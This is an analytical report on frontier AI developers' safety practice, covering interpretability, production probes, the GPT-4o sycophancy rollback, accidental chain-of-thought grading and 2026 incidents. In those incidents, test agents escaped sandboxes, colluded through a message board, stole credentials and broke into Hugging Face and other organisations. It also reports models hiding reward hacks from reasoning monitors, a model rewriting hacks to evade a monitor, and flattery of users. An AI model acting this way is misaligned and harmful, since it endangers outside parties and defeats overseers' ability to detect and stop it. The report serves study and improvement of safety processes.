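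The new priorities leave some questions unanswered. A monitor can flag activity that resembles deception in a particular conversation, but it cannot rule out a dangerous goal that appears only in situations nobody has examined, as a full explanation of the model might. The monitor's descriptions can also be fluent but wrong, and an auditor may find it difficult to tell when they are. If the tools are not yet reliable enough, the goal for 2027 is still some way off.

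The announcement came less than two months after Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI start-up Goodfire, argued that full explanation is easier than most of the field believes. He returned to Inception v1, an early image-recognition model with a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers had taken such neurons as evidence that models pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks this one detects a V shape that cats and cars share. In an early check of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that about 90% of the units he examined had one main job, according to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*. (Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activity separately.)

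Mowshowitz considers the work important but warns that the 90% is not directly comparable with the much lower figures from earlier research. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the post offers little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, as reported in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata and Hilton could both be roughly right, just as someone can know the job of most words in a language without being able to follow a long argument in it. If Cammarata's estimate holds up in the largest models, difficulty will be a weaker reason for putting full explanation aside, and the decision to do so will look more like a choice in favour of urgent work.

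Anthropic has also published a promise that was much easier to check than Amodei's. In February 2026 it promised to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October, after the company compared an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers that summer. Anthropic chose the goal, already had a technical plan for it, and judged the result itself, so this is not strong evidence that it keeps harder promises. The form of the promise is still useful, because the roadmap specified a result, a comparison and a date, so staff knew what would count as finishing. Superalignment's 20% was a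 promise about resources, and nobody outside could see whether the team had received the chips.

### How a method got into Google's Gemini

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction a year before Anthropic's announcement. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now chooses problems that matter for safety and suit its skills. It measures progress by experiments on today's models. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, credits some of the change to Anthropic. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the first example he gives of work that influenced him is Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested. The two changes therefore came at similar times partly because researchers learned from each other, and a shared scientific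 obstacle explains the timing better than either company's routines do.

Some of the same people have described how one of their methods, the probe, reached users. Probes are among the simplest tools in the field. To build one, a researcher records a model's activations while it processes many texts about, say, cyberattacks, and finds the direction in which those activations differ from its activations on other texts. The probe then checks new activations for that direction. This takes almost no extra compute, because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

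In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts failed on long ones, which are common in real use. Averaging over a hundred pages can hide a few dangerous lines. The researchers designed probes that give more weight to the strongest signals, trained them on a wider range of texts, and tested them on long conversations and deliberate attempts at evasion. They also paired the probes with a language model that judged requests more accurately but took too much computation to run on all of them. The probes could handle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to the language model. Google then used these findings to add probes against misuse to the public versions of Gemini.

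Most of this work went into handling long texts, reducing cost and improving robustness, which a paper about a new method could easily leave out. A team that stopped once the probe worked on short texts would have had a publishable result but nothing Google could deploy. The product provided clear measures of success, so this case also fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of incentives. However, it is a single success described by the people who achieved it, and they had no reason to write about the methods Google turned down.

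### Counts of papers, staff and computing

Published papers are the easiest output to count. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) collected 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model read each title and abstract and picked out 2,182 papers on the safety of highly capable systems. The yearly count rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Three categories held 72% of these papers, with each paper counted only in its main category.

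| Main topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (trying to make models misbehave) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Monitoring | 18 | 0.8% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biological risk | 1 | under 0.1% |

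Nearly 94% of the safety papers relied on automatic scores. About 1% studied people, 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audited a system. Papers on AI ethics used each of the last three kinds of evidence at least six times as often. Silva and Oduro's main concern is racial harm. Only eight of the safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. They concede that this is partly because they classified most papers about bias as ethics papers, but the count of eight covers only the safety papers.

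These papers come from everyone who publishes at the ten conferences, including universities and companies, so the shares do not describe any one developer's work. For example, the count of 11 papers on dangerous capabilities leaves out the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic report with their major releases, because those results appear in system cards rather than conference papers. Companies may also have good reasons to keep work on biological weapons secret. Assigning each paper to a single category lowers the small counts further, since a paper that attacks a model to extract weapons advice could be counted as red-teaming instead.

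The labels are imperfect too. A second language model agreed with the first on whether safety was a real aim of a paper in 85% of cases, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. One of the two researchers then examined 131 labels on which the models differed and agreed with the study's label on 96. Errors of this size would hardly change the large categories but could easily change a count of two.

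This concentration could come from access and academic rewards, with no company routine involved. Automatic scores are cheap to produce, reviewers know how to judge them, and anyone can compute them for an open model. Studying a deployed system usually requires records that the developer owns.

Staff counts are scarcer. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of Arb Research's survey of the field, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people worldwide worked on explaining models' internal workings. Anthropic's change of priorities therefore does not end this research, though outsiders usually have to study open models instead of the most capable ones.

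When Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, it also gave staffing figures. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continue during the delay. Moving this many experienced people away from work that earns the company money is better evidence of its priorities than a policy document. But the figures combine alignment with computer security, which the company would need anyway to protect its trade secrets. The share of Anthropic's staff working on safety can't be calculated without the size of the teams that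 people left and joined. It would also help to know how many of the 100 are still in their new roles in a year.

The most important figure about computing power is the share that goes to safety, and it is usually unavailable. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* could find only Google DeepMind's total spending for 2024, £1.3 billion, which excludes most of its computing and does not show safety separately. In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing measures of how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said that it would let outside evaluators working inside the company verify such measures. If OpenAI had done this in 2023, Leike's team and the public could have tracked the promised 20% month by month.

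### Whether automation favours some safety work

AI systems now do part of the research at frontier developers, and this may change which safety tasks are easy enough to finish. Anthropic estimates, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If AI is better at tasks with clear goals and results that are quick to check, companies may finish more of those and leave the rest to overworked people.

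OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, has the most detailed results. In October, the company's agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

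These two figures establish that automation is uneven, but they are weaker evidence than they first appear that clear specification is the reason. Serving code also has a clear goal, because an engineer can measure its speed and check its output. The agents may have failed at it more often because the code is complicated or because a small mistake ruins the result, whereas someone watching a training run can often succeed by noticing that a number has jumped. Staff also chose which tasks to hand over, and they may have tried harder ones in some areas than in others.

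OpenAI's figures are even less informative about safety, because they do not separate safety tasks from the rest and so give no success rate for alignment research. The 79% is mildly encouraging, since watching a training run for a crash resembles watching it for signs of misalignment. But an agent that notices a sudden rise in errors may not be able to tell whether a model is deceiving its supervisors.

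The safety work that companies are known to have automated tends to be quick to check. Anthropic's jailbreak-finding system can check whether the model gave a forbidden answer. OpenAI uses AI agents to provoke misbehaviour in its models. Kramár and colleagues had some early success using an AI system to design better probes and to attack them, scoring each attempt. There is no such score for deciding what counts as harm, or whether a test still measures what it was meant to measure. Those tasks were hard to schedule before automation, and they could now fall further behind even as total safety work grows.

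A company can steer some of this. Anthropic plans to experiment with a 14-day wait after it trains each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, once the company has cleared the model for internal use, researchers may use it for safety, alignment and security work, but not to make future models more capable. This would give safety researchers first use of the company's most capable model. Anthropic could measure the effect by comparing the safety tasks they finish in those two weeks with what they finish in an ordinary two weeks, and by counting how many of those tasks had previously been put off for lack of time.

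## Training and release errors that companies have explained

After a website goes down, its engineers often write a postmortem, a report on what broke, why nobody noticed sooner and what they will change. AI developers now sometimes write similar reports about mistakes in training and release. These reports give more detail about ordinary work than most interviews do, because the writers can look up which tests ran and what the results were.

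### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version praised users too readily, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and some relied on it for very personal advice, so OpenAI treated the behaviour as a safety concern. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

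OpenAI explained the episode twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that Tuesday, it attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term user feedback. Three days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it added that some of its testers had been uneasy about the model, that its release process had no test for sycophancy, and that it had decided to launch anyway. Anyone who read only the first post would have thought the whole problem lay in training. Willison (2025) had called that post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage.

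Several changes combined to cause the training error. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply on several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users, and weights each signal. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Other changes involved the model's memory of its users and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

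An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery. This happens whenever the main signal's share is below 62.5%. Two changes that each lower the share a little can therefore cause harm together even if neither would alone.

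OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual checks.

| Check | What it showed about the update | Influence on the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Results generally looked good, but no test tracked sycophancy | Favoured launch |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers worried about tone and style, and some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Considered, then overruled |
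| Safety tests | Mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with sensitive topics such as suicide and health | Could block a launch, but did not cover flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Decided the matter |

The user trial was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, which had just become part of the training reward. If training had taught the model to win approval at the expense of honesty, that fault would have raised its ratings in the trial.

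The missing sycophancy test resembles the invented company's log test. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, discouraged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and its researchers were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but none of that research had become part of the release process. OpenAI was adding sycophancy tests to that process within days of the rollback, so a lack of scientific knowledge was probably not the main obstacle.

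The missing routine explains only part of the decision. OpenAI knew about the testers' unease and considered holding the update back, but released it because the numbers were favourable. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model concerns rewards for employees, but the same bias towards what a company can measure seems to have affected this launch. OpenAI mentions no rival or deadline in either post, though a company has little reason to mention them.

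The testers' warning is also easy to overrate in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If testers had felt uneasy about most of them, the company could have learned very little from their unease about this one.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only indirect or a matter of judgement. Until then, it had mostly used its tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception to track progress. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even small updates and their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

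### The one-week test of 2024

GPT-4o had already caused a dispute over testing at its release in May 2024. The release was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its framework for catastrophic risks, and staff ran the tests in a single week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Three people told *The Washington Post*, in a July 2024 article reprinted by the *Sun Journal*, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

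An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said the company had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the team that ran the tests thought a week had been enough, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". In April, he and company leaders had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of the model that his team had already tested. The team also practised for weeks beforehand and had people ready in several cities to run tests, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

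Both sides therefore agree that the tests took a week. The fallback plan supports OpenAI's answer, because it gave leaders a way to keep the launch date without releasing a model that had failed. But there is good evidence that the process was hurried. A week leaves little time to repeat a test that gives an odd result, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results. The evidence of harm is weak, since the staff who complained had expected the model to pass and nobody has identified a danger that the tests missed.

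More time would have helped in 2024, when the tests were already a formal part of the release, but would have done less by itself in 2025, because nobody had a sycophancy test to run. Leaders' choice of release date explains the short testing period in 2024 better than a missing routine does, and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI in February 2024, described a wider pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet release dates. Unlike the sycophancy episode, the one-week test became public because staff spoke anonymously to a newspaper.

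### Accidental grading of the chain of thought

Other mistakes happened inside the training code, where no user could notice them. Developers often read a model's chain of thought to check for cheating, but they try not to grade it. Suppose a model writes that it will make a program print the expected answer, and then does so. If a grader reads this plan and lowers the score, the model can score better either by giving up the trick or by not mentioning it. A grader that cannot detect the trick in the program itself rewards both equally.

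OpenAI's researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating could teach it to hide its intentions, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI study says punishing AI models for lying doesn't help*. They used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of an unreleased model as it worked through coding tasks. The model sometimes ended a program early to avoid doing the work, and openly wrote that it was cheating. Penalising such thoughts could improve its performance for a while, but some misbehaviour continued.

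Google measured a similar effect in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, including Gemini 4 Argon. The results come from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

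If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning. The model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of that run as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

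OpenAI disclosed on 7 May 2026 that it had accidentally graded the reasoning, or chains of thought, of some released models while training them. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a news post on the community site Skool, the models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and some smaller "mini" models. OpenAI had shown a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that the language models used as graders could see the chains of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. OpenAI discovered the problem when it ran a new system for detecting such grading on past training.

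OpenAI concluded that substantial damage was unlikely. Graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that could not. A measure of how easily a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments that deliberately graded reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties the researchers examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, changed little.

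Redwood Research mostly agreed, and its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had raised. The remaining concern is about rare effects. For example, a model might mention wanting power in one attempt out of a thousand and be penalized only then. It could learn to stop mentioning this while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and OpenAI's measurements might not change. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the error had suppressed something of this kind.

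Even a small share of training can involve a lot of text. The reviewer guessed that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text. On that guess, if seeing the reasoning had changed the score in 1% of the attempts that the faulty grader judged, the error would have affected about 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI considers the real amount of training commercially sensitive and did not publish it.

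A month earlier, in its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic had reported a larger error: code calculating rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved office work, a small set of science and engineering tasks, and operating a computer through its graphical interface. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

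Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to hide its reasoning or keep secrets. In one test, the model had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long chains of thought, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. This is weak evidence that the error had an effect, because a more capable model might have improved anyway.

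### How the errors got past each company

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes two earlier Anthropic errors similar to the Mythos one. A separate fault had exposed less than 0.01% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The error with the older Claude Opus 4 seems to have happened because Anthropic had not made clear whether its staff should avoid grading the reasoning. A better check would not have fixed that, because staff had no clear rule to check against.

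Redwood Research suspects the 8% error happened because many groups were building training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for keeping the reasoning out of every grader, though it calls this speculation. If it is right, the company could have broken its own rule even though each group did its job well.

A simple inspection would probably have found the fault. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% of the examples contain a chain of thought, the chance of missing all of them is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had only about a 1% chance of finding the smaller Opus 4.6 fault, which occurred at a rate of 0.01%. To find rare faults, engineers could write a program that takes a finished attempt, changes only the reasoning and has it graded again. If the score changed by more than the grader's normal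 random variation, the grader must be reading the reasoning.

Redwood estimates that noticing the error in the earlier models should have taken someone a few hours, and building a fairly reliable check a couple of weeks. Redwood is an outsider and made these estimates after the cause was known. If they are even roughly right, neither the time required nor the difficulty of the science explains why the error lasted through three models.

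Differences in priorities do not explain these mistakes well either. Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on the chain of thought, so its staff may have been less careful about protecting it. But Redwood had heard that people at OpenAI put a lot of effort into protecting theirs, and OpenAI made a similar mistake. Both companies had a rule that their training code failed to enforce, which supports the explanation based on routines. OpenAI's effort may still have mattered afterwards, because the company built the scanner that found the problem.

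The companies have disclosed different amounts about their fixes. OpenAI now has an automatic scan that could catch the same fault before it affects another model. Google hid the reasoning from the grader in its affected run. Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google also scans its training environments for weaknesses and has a rule against using its monitors' output as a training signal. Anthropic mentions no new check in its account of the error, but it cut some text at that point from the public version.

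Even if graders never see a model's reasoning, it may still become unreliable as evidence. Developers train new models partly on text from older ones, so habits can pass from one generation to the next. Anthropic traces this chain back to early models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Rewards for a polished final answer can also change how a model writes its private reasoning. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that such effects matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning did, and warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on such accidents.

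Some gaps in testing exist because researchers have not yet developed the tests. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any other current model at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released it, and no release checklist could have included it, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist.

### Errors that stay private

Anyone using ChatGPT could see the flattery, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about it. Outsiders had no comparable way to discover the accidental grading, so the companies deserve some credit for reporting it. But a company that reports no such errors has not necessarily made fewer of them, and ranking companies by the number they admit would favor those that don't check. When Redwood Research criticized Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this kind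 of pressure, and within weeks OpenAI disclosed its own error.

Postmortems also leave out the errors that staff caught in time. OpenAI's two posts about the flattering model would read the same whether the company had a good process that stopped 49 of 50 harmful updates before launch or a poor one that stopped one of two. Readers can learn from the posts how one fault got through, but not how often faults do or whether safety tests are omitted more often than other tests.

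The companies also decide which facts and comparisons to publish. Mowshowitz complains that Google compares Argon with different older models on different measures so that Argon always comes out ahead, most clearly in the sycophancy results. Outside reviewers can correct some of this. Redwood Research struggled to assess OpenAI's draft until the company added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Even then, Redwood found OpenAI's case reasonable if the reader trusts the company to report fairly, but unconvincing if the reader assumes it reports evidence selectively.

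A company can plant errors to estimate how many real ones it misses. Anthropic did this with its monitor for reward hacking during training, which flagged about 90% of a set of realistic hacks often enough to count as a severe issue. The misses included models that did only the part of a task the grader would check, and a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor had reliably caught. With one attempt at each, the model got none below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and a view of the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded with about 40%. Developers could test a scan for accidental grading of the chain of thought in the same way, by letting a few graders see it in a practice run and counting how many of those graders the scan finds.

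## Incident reports on agents that broke out of test environments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) on 26 August. Most of the report covers the hacking, but it also describes what staff had noticed beforehand and what they decided to do, which companies seldom publish.

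The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in programs. They got out of their sealed test environment through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, then used leaked login details and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's servers. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 that joined the attack. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

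### What staff noticed and decided

The trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent left a note in the software service asking other agents for a file it needed that was missing from its task. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board, which OpenAI had not intended. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
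|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic crashed the software service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' access and blocked the known flaws |
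| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to the agents, and their stolen login details matched those missing from Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The team in May and the responders on 27 June had both recognised that agents were using the service as a message board. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the outage as a break-in and repaired the damage. Rebuilding the service wiped the board, but only as a side effect. On 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, agents got back onto the internet and built a new board.

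OpenAI wrote that behaviour like this does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It plans to specify which teams must respond and who may stop a test, which suggests that responsibility had been unclear. A security engineer who traces an alert to the company's own test may conclude there is no intruder and close the case. An alignment researcher might have found the same evidence alarming, because agents that were supposed to be isolated were cooperating.

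OpenAI's report has no count of earlier alerts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the decision of 27 June to let the test continue was reasonable. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so signs of hacking during the test were not strange in themselves. If on-call staff had seen dozens of similar alerts and all were harmless, letting the test continue was a sensible habit, although Vaughan thought NASA's engineers came to accept damaged seals through a similar run of harmless warnings. If the staff had never seen agents move through the company's network before, they made a serious mistake.

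In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter summary published the same day, it wrote "should" instead of "could".

The alert that exposed the incident came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including login details for the security tool that had raised the alert.

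### Safeguards that covered other work

When customers use OpenAI's models, classifiers block dangerous requests, standing instructions limit what the model should do, and a second model can review risky actions before the first one takes them. None of these safeguards were in place during the July tests. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement, on 21 July, that it had intentionally left them off because the test was meant to measure the models' hacking ability.

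Developers have a good reason to turn off a model's classifiers when testing its hacking ability. Suppose a model could solve 60 of 100 hacking problems, but a classifier stops it on 50 of those. With the classifier on, it would score only 10. The company would then underestimate what a criminal could do with the model after getting round the classifier, and it might choose safeguards that were too weak. Anthropic turns off its own classifiers for the same reason, and argues that doing so is safe only if the test environment is properly contained.

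The argument does not apply to a monitor that only reads an agent's chain of thought and alerts someone when the agent leaves the test, because this would not lower the agent's score on legitimate attempts. Before the incident, OpenAI had such monitors on most of its internal use of coding agents and many of its main training runs, but not on these tests. According to the technical report, the company had concentrated on monitoring internal coding rather than research jobs.

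That choice may have seemed reasonable at the time. Coding agents work directly on OpenAI's real systems, whereas the company believed its hacking tests were isolated. Monitoring also takes computing power, so staff had a reason to use it where they saw the most risk. But this left isolation as the main protection against agents that OpenAI was encouraging to exploit software, and monitoring would have been most useful if that isolation failed.

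OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. In one message OpenAI published, an agent reasoned that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked login and that this was "arguably unauthorized". But OpenAI made the estimate after adjusting its monitors, for its investigation, to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the current system includes those adjustments, the agents were easier for it to detect than they would have been for a monitor in July.

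The estimate also covers only detection. Staff saw unauthorised internet access about six weeks before the breach, and two weeks before the breach they decided to let a suspicious test continue. On both occasions the company had far more than a day's warning. An alert from a monitor would have helped only if the person who received it understood the danger and had the authority to stop the test.

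After the incident, OpenAI also tried adding some of its customer safeguards to ExploitGym. With the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold, though the company describes some of these experiments as preliminary. If the result holds, OpenAI could have closed part of the gap between research and production with little effort by adding written instructions. Some instructions might lower a model's score by making it too cautious, but one that only marks which machines are off limits should leave its ability to solve the task mostly intact.

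A second escape, on 20 September, tested the new arrangements. An agent in training found a gap in the network restrictions and sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, one of which asked for the capital of France. The monitoring now covered the right place. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that a reviewer acknowledged the monitor's alert within three minutes, but the automatic stop failed, so the run that Robinson described continued until someone ended it by hand. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company's security upgrades since July had not been sufficient.

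### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Each unsolved task therefore came up, on average, about 47 times as often as each of the other 700:

(93% ÷ 198) / (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Wijk and colleagues likewise found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. Many soon worked out how to produce the expected answer without solving the problem, but kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had reached it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

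Checking tasks and removing the broken ones is maintenance, and at least some of it was not done here. ExploitGym's developers had warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI could have listed the 198 tasks from its own past results, given agents less time on them, or let agents report a task as broken. Instead, it let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the test environment and find the message board.

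Deleting the 198 tasks would have been a poor solution, because a hard test needs problems that today's models cannot solve, or it will be useless for the next model. Wijk and colleagues point out that it can also be difficult to prove that a weakness in a program is impossible to exploit. Scientific difficulty explains some of the missing maintenance on these tasks.

That excuse is weaker for the earlier training tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but OpenAI had blocked its access to the internet. Another agent had to set a social media post to a particular time on a site with no function for doing so. It took control of the machine and changed the time anyway, and the training code rewarded it. A program could have caught the first fault by checking whether each task's files were available. OpenAI says it tries to repair such tasks, but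 that the scale of its training and small configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every task works. If French-Owen was right that researchers at OpenAI seldom take on dull problems, they would probably leave this kind of work undone.

These faults also affected the model's behavior outside the tasks in which they occurred. OpenAI found that the research model tried to probe systems outside its task more often as one of its training runs progressed. The model carried this behavior over to ExploitGym.

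Anthropic has some experimental support for this explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes training a model on 80 of the company's real environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its test environment and attack outside companies. The same model before this training did not go as far, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment exposed the model to faulty tasks much more heavily than normal training does, and another model simulated all the tools. The results show that faulty tasks can produce this behaviour, but not how much of OpenAI's incident they caused.

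In a spring 2026 review, Anthropic also flagged more than 10% of its production environments for problems including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Its engineers had been building environments faster than its systems could check them. In some cases, an automatic monitor had flagged a faulty environment but a human reviewer had dismissed the warning as a false alarm, so a routine check can fail when people have too many alerts to judge.

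### Anthropic's own hacking tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three other organisations. In the most serious case, it got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a harmful program it put online ran on 15 real machines.

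The tests took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. As at OpenAI, the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public models.

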